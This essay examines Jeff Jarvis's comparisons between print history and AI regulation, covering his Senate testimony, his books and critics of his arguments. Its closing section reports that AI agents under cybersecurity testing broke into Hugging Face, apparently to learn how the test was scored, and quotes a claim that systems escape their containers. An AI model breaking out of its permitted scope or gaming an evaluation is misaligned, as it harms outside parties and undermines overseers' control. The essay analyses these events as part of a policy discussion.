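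How far the argument from print history applies to AI depends on the rule. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release does not suppress ideas. A ban on publishing models openly would be closer to censorship, and Jarvis told the Forum that open models let researchers and poorer countries use technology they could not otherwise afford. Rules about what a chatbot may say on religion or politics would be closer still. The argument about talent probably applies best, because burdensome rules on one line of research will push people into another. That was a loss for astronomy, but a rule against helping models design pathogens would be meant to drive people away from that work.

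### The Senate hearing

Jarvis used the same history when he testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on AI and journalism on 10 January 2024. The other witnesses were the chief executive of the magazine company Condé Nast and the heads of two trade associations, one for publishers and one for broadcasters. *Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* (Jarvis, 2024) opens with three lessons.

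Jarvis began with copyright, disputing the claim *The New York Times* made in its suit against OpenAI that strong copyright had protected news gathering since the nation's founding. He pointed out that the Copyright Act of 1790 covered only maps, charts and books, and that copyright law did not cover newspapers until 1909. This corrects the *Times*'s history, but newspaper copyright, now more than a century old, may still be a good protection.

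His next example was the Post Office Act of 1792, which let newspapers send one another copies for free. Papers employed "scissors editors" to reprint articles from other papers, and Jarvis says the government intended this to create a network for news, and with it a nation. Congress was only three years old when it passed this subsidy, so the example supports early rules that help information spread, rather than leaving a new medium alone. Editors who took articles also supplied some in return, while AI companies that copy newspapers offer them no such trade by default.

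The last lesson was about radio. In 1933 American newspaper publishers threatened to stop printing programme listings unless broadcasters signed the Biltmore Agreement. The agreement limited radio to two news bulletins a day, without advertising, made stations buy their news from the newspapers' wire services, and barred commentators from discussing an event for twelve hours. Publishers said that radio endangered democracy, and Jarvis heard the same tone in the *Times* suit. The episode is good evidence that an industry under threat will present its own losses as the public's. It is weaker evidence about regulation, because the agreement was a private bargain.

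Jarvis then asked whether AI should have the rights journalists have, "the right to read, the right to learn". Some people objected that a program has no rights. In a blog post after the hearing, *In the echo chamber* (2024), he replied that he had been speaking metaphorically, because a right to learn for Google or Meta would have been poorly received. He argued that requiring AI companies to license everything would leave them with fewer rights than newspapers, whose reporters reuse one another's facts every day. He considers training a model fair use but accepts that there is a legitimate debate about products that quote paywalled articles.

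Jarvis told the senators that it is "irresponsible to use large language models where facts matter", because the models only predict words, and he named CNET and Gannett among the companies that had published articles full of errors. On policy, he asked governments to base decisions that affect internet rights on "rational proof of harms", and not on protecting old industries or on moral panic in the media. He called this a Hippocratic Oath for the internet. The medical comparison is an odd choice, because drug regulators require manufacturers to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. Jarvis also complained in the blog post that AI companies had rushed to market without enough research into harm. If he is right, the proof he wants governments to wait for may not exist until someone makes the companies produce it.

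Jarvis also used print history to argue against holding an AI model liable for everything people do with it. Rulers first punished printers, then booksellers and finally authors, and he thinks blaming the model would be like blaming the press for what it prints. The comparison works for someone who tells a chatbot to write a libel, but much less well for the court cases a chatbot invented, because a press prints only what its operator has set in type.

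Danielle Coffey, who represented more than 2,200 publishers, told the senators that harm had already occurred. In *Statement of Danielle Coffey* (2024), she said that AI companies had copied articles without permission, some from behind paywalls, and that their products competed with the originals by giving readers summaries, excerpts and even whole articles. She asked Congress to require companies to record and disclose what they train on, and to ensure that developers design systems responsibly "rather than mitigating after the fact". Such a disclosure rule would be compatible with Jarvis's wish to study the technology first.

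*Summary of Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law Hearing* (2024), a memorandum by the law firm Akin Gump, records her colleagues' answers. Jarvis had written that publishers can simply opt out. Roger Lynch of Condé Nast said that opting out came too late, because companies had already trained their models, and that many small publishers could go out of business before the courts reached a decision. This was the hearing's best reply to the idea that there is time. But Curtis LeGeyt, speaking for the broadcasters, thought new law might be premature if existing law covered AI.

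Both sides also cited evidence much more recent than 1933. Canada had passed a law to make large platforms pay for linking to news, and Meta removed the links instead. According to Jarvis, Facebook lost no traffic and publishers lost up to a third of theirs. Lynch said a similar law in Australia had led publishers to rehire journalists. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said that Congress had to act faster on AI than it had on social media.

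### Other lessons from the same history

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, uses Gutenberg to argue for oversight. In Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024), he agrees with Jarvis that nobody can control the technology itself, since printers across Europe copied the press and programmers are now copying open AI models. He infers that governments should supervise its effects. He thinks existing law can deal with AI-assisted fraud and discrimination, while privacy and competition need new rules for digital platforms. He also wants new expert agencies, set up in advance and able to move quickly, to deal with effects that nobody can yet foresee.

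Jarvis and Wheeler both start from the premise that the future is unknown, but they recommend opposite policies. The history of print doesn't show which policy is right. Wheeler's precedent is Pope Leo X's 1515 rule on Church approval of books, which Wheeler admits was "ham-handed" and which did not stop Luther two years later.

Wheeler also writes that printing "democratized" human inquiry. Sonja Drimmer, a historian of art and books, attacked that kind of language in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge* (2025). She criticizes people who promote AI, such as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and mentions neither Wheeler nor Jarvis. She argues that a press achieves nothing without paper, roads, and customers who can already read. She also argues that making a commodity cheaper is not democracy, and that plenty of what printers sold was rubbish. Her point about paper and readers also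 weakens Dewar's comparison of countries, because the Netherlands and Italy differed in much more than censorship.

In *Understanding technology regulation through history* (2025), Ali Ekber Cinar, a doctoral candidate in law at McGill University, traces English press law from the 1470s to the Statute of Anne. The authorities welcomed printing at first. In 1484 (2024 in Gutenberg years), Parliament exempted foreign printers and booksellers from its restrictions on foreign traders. The state imposed limits once it saw the press as a threat. In 1557 the Crown gave the Stationers' Company the exclusive right to print for sale in England, which gave the state a means of control and the guild a monopoly. Cinar finds that only disruptive outside events could correct such an alliance between state and guild, and that economic power mattered most in determining who shaped the rules.

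Cinar relies mainly on other historians' work, uses the English case to look for patterns, and warns that AI's scale and speed have no direct historical parallel. His findings support one of Jarvis's fears, that big companies will use regulation to shut out small ones, but his remedy is to involve more kinds of people in making the rules. "Today's tech giants influence how AI is governed," he said in McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025). If money decides who shapes the rules, waiting carries a risk that Jarvis leaves out, because the largest AI companies may be richer and harder to overrule by the time anyone writes them. The Stationers kept their hold on English printing for well over a century, until Parliament let the Licensing Act lapse in 1695.

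## From The Web We Weave to Hot Type, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, nine months after the Senate hearing, Jarvis published *The Web We Weave*, which defends the internet against people who want to fix it by law. Most of the book is about who is to blame for the internet's problems. Bonnie Kristian's review in Christianity Today, *The Internet's Sins Are Our Sins. But It Shouldn't Escape All Blame* (2024), quotes Jarvis on racism, division and ignorance: "The technology did not cause them—we did." He works through seven sins that critics attribute to the internet (hate, lies, greed, the corruption of youth, addiction, excess and hubris) and concludes each time that people brought the fault with them. He thinks newspapers and politicians have turned these complaints into a moral panic, or alarm out of proportion to the evidence, like earlier panics over novels, comic books, radio and television.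 His publisher warns, in Hachette's *The Web We Weave*, that more regulation "could ruin the web before we are finished building it".

Jarvis treats AI in much the same way, classing it with "the printing press and steam, the transmitter and the automobile" as a tool that people can use well or badly. He thinks the output of generative AI can show us the prejudices in the huge amounts of human writing it was trained on. He also wants schools to spend less time on memorising and composition, since machines can now do both.

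The automobile fits awkwardly on that list. For decades American carmakers blamed crashes on bad drivers, often correctly. In 1966 Congress began setting safety standards for the vehicles themselves, and over the next fifty years deaths per mile driven fell by about three quarters. Much of the improvement came from changes to the cars, though better roads and drink-driving laws also helped.

### The evidence, and the covenants

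Jarvis has a stronger case against some of the particular accusations. One is that recommendation algorithms shut people in filter bubbles, where they meet only opinions like their own. The media scholar Axel Bruns reviewed the research in *Are Filter Bubbles Real?* (2019) and found little sign that most people live in one. Jarvis also describes research in which a change of algorithm led people to spend far less time on Facebook and Instagram, evidently the experiment that Andrew Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023. For three months around the 2020 US election, they showed some users posts in chronological order instead of a ranked feed. The users' political attitudes barely changed. This counts against the idea that ranking is what divides Americans, though three months is a short time, and the experiment couldn't undo any effects that years of ranked feeds had already had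 on politicians and newspapers.

He also relies on the third-person effect, the tendency to believe that media sway other people but not oneself. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named it in 1983, and later researchers have found it many times. It is a good reason to be suspicious of people who want to restrict everyone else's reading but are untroubled by their own. But it only describes a gap between two beliefs, and the same gap would appear if media swayed everyone and people failed to notice it in themselves.

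Jarvis wants covenants instead of most regulation. These would be voluntary agreements in which users, companies, technologists, governments and researchers set out what they owe one another. He takes the model partly from his sister, a Presbyterian minister, who pointed out that a covenant such as marriage can change as circumstances do. He writes that legislators might impose rules on companies that refuse, and that governments could start by expecting companies to negotiate covenants in public. Kristian asks what such an expectation is, "if not regulation backed by force". She also doubts that she and Mark Zuckerberg can have a covenant, since they do not know each other. Kirkus Reviews' unsigned review of *The Web We Weave* complains that Jarvis has no blueprint for any of this. The complaint is fair, because a covenant needs some penalty for breaking it, and an individual Facebook user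 can do little except leave if the company breaks one.

Kristian mainly objects to the idea that tools are neutral. A hammer leaves calluses on the hand that uses it, and she thinks technologies shape their users' habits in the same way. Wendy Grossman, a technology writer, gives examples from software design in netwars' *The Web We Weave*. The developers of Mastodon, a social network, originally left out the option to quote someone else's post with a comment because they believed it encouraged pile-ons. AOL's chat rooms held only 23 people at a time, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig remarked in 1999 that nobody could start a revolution in one. Users of these services may be as good or bad as people anywhere, but design decisions change what they can do to each other. Grossman says Jarvis has little to say about such decisions.

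### Why a panic can still be right

If Jarvis is right that most alarms about new media were exaggerated, the next one is less likely to be sound, but the past record alone can't show whether it is. His list is also selective. People remember the scare over comic books as a panic because comics turned out to be fairly harmless, and nobody counts the early warnings about cigarettes or leaded petrol as panics. Jarvis could reply that those were warnings about poisons, and that software that writes text has more in common with comics. That is reasonable for a chatbot that writes bad essays, but less obviously so for software that operates other people's computers.

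The comics case is also an example of how to show that an alarm was baseless. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told Americans that comics were making children delinquent, and publishers adopted a strict code that year. Carol Tilley, a historian of comics, went through Wertham's files and reported in 2012 that he had altered and combined what children told him. She discredited his evidence by checking it, with little reference to his motives.

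In *The Web We Weave* Jarvis often attacks his opponents' motives. He calls the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others who worry about children and phones "moral entrepreneurs" and "paternalistic prigs" in search of fame and book deals. Kristian accuses him of brushing aside a great deal of research. Jarvis could instead have drawn on other psychologists' criticisms of that research. Candice Odgers, reviewing Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* in *Nature* in 2024, argued that most of the data are correlational, and that young people who already have problems may use social media more.

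### The Linotype

Jarvis returned to the history of print in *Hot Type*, published in the summer of 2026, which is about the machine that ended four centuries of setting type by hand. Before then, a compositor took each letter from a case, built up a line, spaced it to the right width, and sorted the letters back into the case after printing. The fastest compositors had a following, and according to Wright's *Twilight of the Velocipede*, typesetting races drew crowds in the thousands and helped women in the trade push for equal treatment.

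By the 1870s newspapers had steam presses, cheap paper and the telegraph, and only typesetting still slowed them down. Jarvis (2026), in *The Linotype and the Invention of Mass Media*, counts three hundred failed attempts to mechanise it. He says the inventors were "seeing the future in the analog of the past", and built machines that copied one or two of the compositor's tasks. Ottmar Mergenthaler, a German watchmaker in Baltimore, had never been a printer. His machine lined up small letter moulds and filled them with molten metal to cast a whole line as one piece. Printers could melt the used lines down for the next day's paper, so nobody had to sort letters any more. Jarvis's explanation of the failures is convincing, but a little awkward for him, because he also uses the past to understand something new when he places the internet on a timeline taken from Gutenberg.

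The *New York Tribune* installed the first working Linotype in July 1886. Seven years later, 113 American newspapers were running 845 of the machines, and by 1897 more than 3,000 were in use at 741 newspapers. The Linotype had spread through much of the newspaper industry in little more than a decade, whereas Jarvis in 2023 had taken comfort from how slowly print had its effects.

The machine soon displaced 100 compositors. Losses across the trade were smaller than that suggests, because publishers spent the savings on longer papers, which needed more type. The International Typographical Union also accepted the machine early and insisted that its own members operate it. Jarvis cites a congressional commission of 1900, which found that each printing worker was producing 20, 30 or even 100 times as much as before, and he wishes Congress could study AI as well. The union began bargaining over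 who would run the machines, and for what wage, in the late 1880s, before the study, which is probably part of why its members came through so well.

Their protection lasted about a century. The Spectator's *How a young inventor with no printing experience revolutionised the newspaper world* (2026) notes that the story ends in 1986 at Wapping in London, where Rupert Murdoch replaced the Linotype with photographic typesetting and the print unions went on strike and lost.

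Mark Twain, who had set type as a boy, backed a rival machine. He had thought a typesetting machine impossible because he believed setting type required thought, but when he watched one built by James Paige, he invested $2,000 on the spot. Jarvis (2026), in *Mark Twain warned us about AI over a century ago*, puts Twain's eventual loss at about $200,000, which Kirkus Reviews' *Hot Type* converts to $7 million today. Paige's machine imitated a human compositor, and he never stopped adjusting it.

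Jarvis finds a warning about AI in Twain's fiction. He sees disillusionment with technology in the end of *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court*, where the hero blows up the modern world he has built. But Twain published that novel in 1889, when he still expected Paige's machine to make him rich, and he didn't go bankrupt until five years later. The unfinished *No. 44, The Mysterious Stranger* is more promising. In it, ghostly "Duplicates" of printers turn out endless pages in a fifteenth-century printing shop, and Jarvis asks whether large language models are their descendants. He connects them with the "Textpocalypse", a flood of machine-made text so large that people can no longer communicate reliably. The literary scholar Matthew Kirschenbaum had predicted it in an essay that *Thoughts on the Textpocalypse* (Heckman, 2023) was calling well known by May 2023. In the novel, though,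 the Duplicates appear because the printers are on strike, and they do the strikers' work without pay, so Twain seems to have been thinking about labour at least as much as about too many words.

The parallel between the Linotype and language models holds for the quantity of text but fails for authorship, because a Linotype operator set words that a reporter had written and an editor had approved, while a language model supplies the words. A newspaper could print twice as many pages in 1900 as in 1880 and still name someone responsible for every line.

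Reviewers have liked *Hot Type*. Kirkus found it "immensely readable", and The Spectator's reviewer thought the chapter on the boom in newspapers and magazines was as clear an essay on mass media as one could hope for. The same reviewer describes a 1930s mural in the New York Public Library that shows the history of writing in four scenes, of Moses, a medieval scribe, Gutenberg and Mergenthaler, though hardly anyone would include Mergenthaler now. Andrew Pettegree endorsed the book, as he had the 2023 one. In a comment quoted by Awesome Books, he accepts Jarvis's main historical claim, that steam, the telegraph and photography could not have produced mass media without a faster way to set type. All three praise the history, but none discusses the comparison with AI.

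### The people who make AI

On his website, Jarvis says that *Hot Type* (2026) links Twain's Gilded Age to a present one with its "barons of bits and AI". He has criticized these barons since at least November 2023. In a post called *Artificial General Bullshit. AI, AGI, and its other hallucinations…*, he was pleased that people at an AI conference had quickly dismissed artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at nearly any task), and suggested that language models "might prove to be a parlor trick". In *The Web We Weave* he called the developers "AI boys" and, according to Kristian, wanted control of the technology taken from them once they had launched it.

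By 2026 many of the warnings about AI were coming from people who worked on it. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, saying that AI threatened humanity's existence. Days later Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for slowing the development of powerful models, according to the editors' note above *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026).

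Jarvis thought the press had fallen for it. He wanted reporters to write about the leaders' philosophies instead, according to Downes (2026), whose *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story* is a comment on Jarvis's article of the same name. Jarvis grouped these philosophies under TESCREAL, an acronym that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres devised for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism. He added that many of the leaders had left college early, so their manifestos read like the work of "freeze-dried sophomores". Downes called the article overstated, crude and too long, "but it's not wrong". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg did leave college early, but Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have doctorates.

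Jarvis (2026) went further that November in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, arguing that the companies and the public use the same words, including "safety" and "regulation", for different things, and that the companies do this to confuse people. He says most people use "future" to mean next year or perhaps the next generation, while longtermists mean the lives of 10^54 people yet to come, compared with which present injustice looks trivial. He defines AI doomers as people who say their own technology could destroy humanity and that they should therefore have "unfettered control over it".

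Some of this is a useful guide to real beliefs. Several influential people in AI do expect minds to run on computers one day, and a reader who doesn't know this will misunderstand what they mean by humanity's potential. But Jarvis gets a number of things wrong:

- He writes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom lost his Oxford institute when racist emails came out. Bostrom's offensive email, from 1996, became public in January 2023. The institute closed in April 2024, and by its own account the university's philosophy faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020.
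- He says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that superhuman AI would kill everyone, wants AI destroyed with thermonuclear weapons. In *Time* in 2023 Yudkowsky proposed an international ban, enforced if necessary by air strikes on illegal data centres, and said governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to uphold it. That is alarming enough, but it is a different proposal.
- He quotes a 2010 post in which Amodei, choosing between two health charities, judged an adult's death two or three times worse than an infant's, and he connects this to eugenics. Many people will find the judgment cold. Health economists make similar ones when they divide up a budget, and the World Health Organization's measure of disease long gave extra weight to the years of young adulthood.

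He also complains that Hachette "cynically" published Yudkowsky's book. Hachette's imprint Basic Books published *The Web We Weave*.

The definition of a doomer is the most serious problem, because it leaves out most of the people it is meant to describe. Yudkowsky doesn't want anyone to control superhuman AI, because he doesn't want anyone to build it. Coxon gave up a job. Amodei fits better, because he runs a company that builds what he warns about, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same month as the glossary, he asked for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. People who work on a technology they fear usually argue that others will build it anyway, and less carefully. That argument is convenient for them, but Jarvis is wrong to call their position illogical.

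Other writers support Jarvis's position better than his own definition does. Stoller thinks the immediate danger is that AI companies will write the rules that govern them, which could be true even if all of Amodei's proposals are sincere. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders believe what they say and work on the systems themselves, but argues that their belief is no reason for anyone else to share it. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing camps, which is more accurate than a division between cultists and everyone else.

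### What Jarvis now accepts from governments

Jarvis has never opposed all regulation. Grossman lists what Jarvis would accept in it: transparency, accountability, disclosure, redress, and a focus on behaviour instead of content. These fit his 2023 position better than they may seem to, because a company can report an accident or compensate a victim without anyone predicting what AI will be used for. They are harder to reconcile with his remark to the World Economic Forum that it was "too soon to think we can control" the internet, because companies behave differently when they expect to pay for damage, which makes redress a form of control.

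By November 2026 his sympathies had moved further. The glossary opens with the US midterm elections, and he agrees with *Politico* that "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates" united in them against AI companies and their data centres. He objects only to the headline, which called the winners doomers. Two years earlier he had treated alarm about children online as a leading example of moral panic. He may have changed his mind about the alarm, or he may only have come to worry more about the AI companies than about the people raising it.

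The journalist Karl Bode holds a more consistent version of this view. Bode (2026) argues in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that talk of doomsday distracts people from the failure of public regulators. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, he still called the doomsday coverage false but granted that rushed AI could kill people on a large scale. His criticism of the panic thus leads him to demand working regulators.

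### A press and an agent

In 2023 Jarvis said that the danger came from people, not from the technology. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored.

People made the decisions that led to the break-in. OpenAI's staff built the agents, designed the test and trusted the barriers around it. Of Jarvis's seven sins, hubris might apply. But unlike a press, an agent is a program that chooses its own steps towards a goal it is given, so nobody at OpenAI had to be hateful or greedy for the break-in to happen. The third-person effect doesn't apply either, since nobody was trying to persuade anyone.

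Ted Underwood, a literary scholar, makes the best case for comparing AI with print. He calls AI a cultural technology, meaning that it passes on and acts out patterns of behaviour, as libraries, the printing press and language do. That is quite a good description of a language model answering questions. But in *The marionette theater of AI*, Underwood also writes about agents on social media that, unlike a library, make plans, decide to remember particular people and keep notes so that they can. Matthew Butterick, a typographer and lawyer who is suing AI companies on behalf of authors and so has no reason to flatter them, draws a similar distinction about risk. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he thinks films have taught people to fear malicious machines, when a failure of alignment, in which a system pursues something its makers did not intend, is much more likely. He says systems are already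 hacking their way out of their containers.

Jarvis could reply that people in the 1880s called the Linotype a thinking machine, though it worked by cams and hot metal. That is a fair warning against reading a mind into software, but a break-in does the same damage whether or not the program understands what it is doing. He could also borrow from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI belongs with electricity and the internet and that it is a mistake to treat it as a separate kind of thing. Electricity is a better comparison than print here because it can kill people without anyone intending it, and societies dealt with that danger through wiring codes, inspectors and fuses.

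Jarvis's strongest reply is that if OpenAI let its agents loose on someone else's computers, OpenAI should answer for it, and talk of uncontrollable machines may help the company avoid doing so. Courts already hold employers liable for what their employees do at work, and owners for some of what their animals do, without deciding that the employer or owner wanted the harm. This reply would preserve much of what Jarvis believes about blame, but it would also commit him to holding a maker liable for what its system does, at least when the system acts on its own. That is hard to reconcile with his warning to senators in 2024 that blaming the model would be like blaming the press. He also asked them to wait for proof of harm before making rules, and Hugging Face can supply that proof for agents of this kind.
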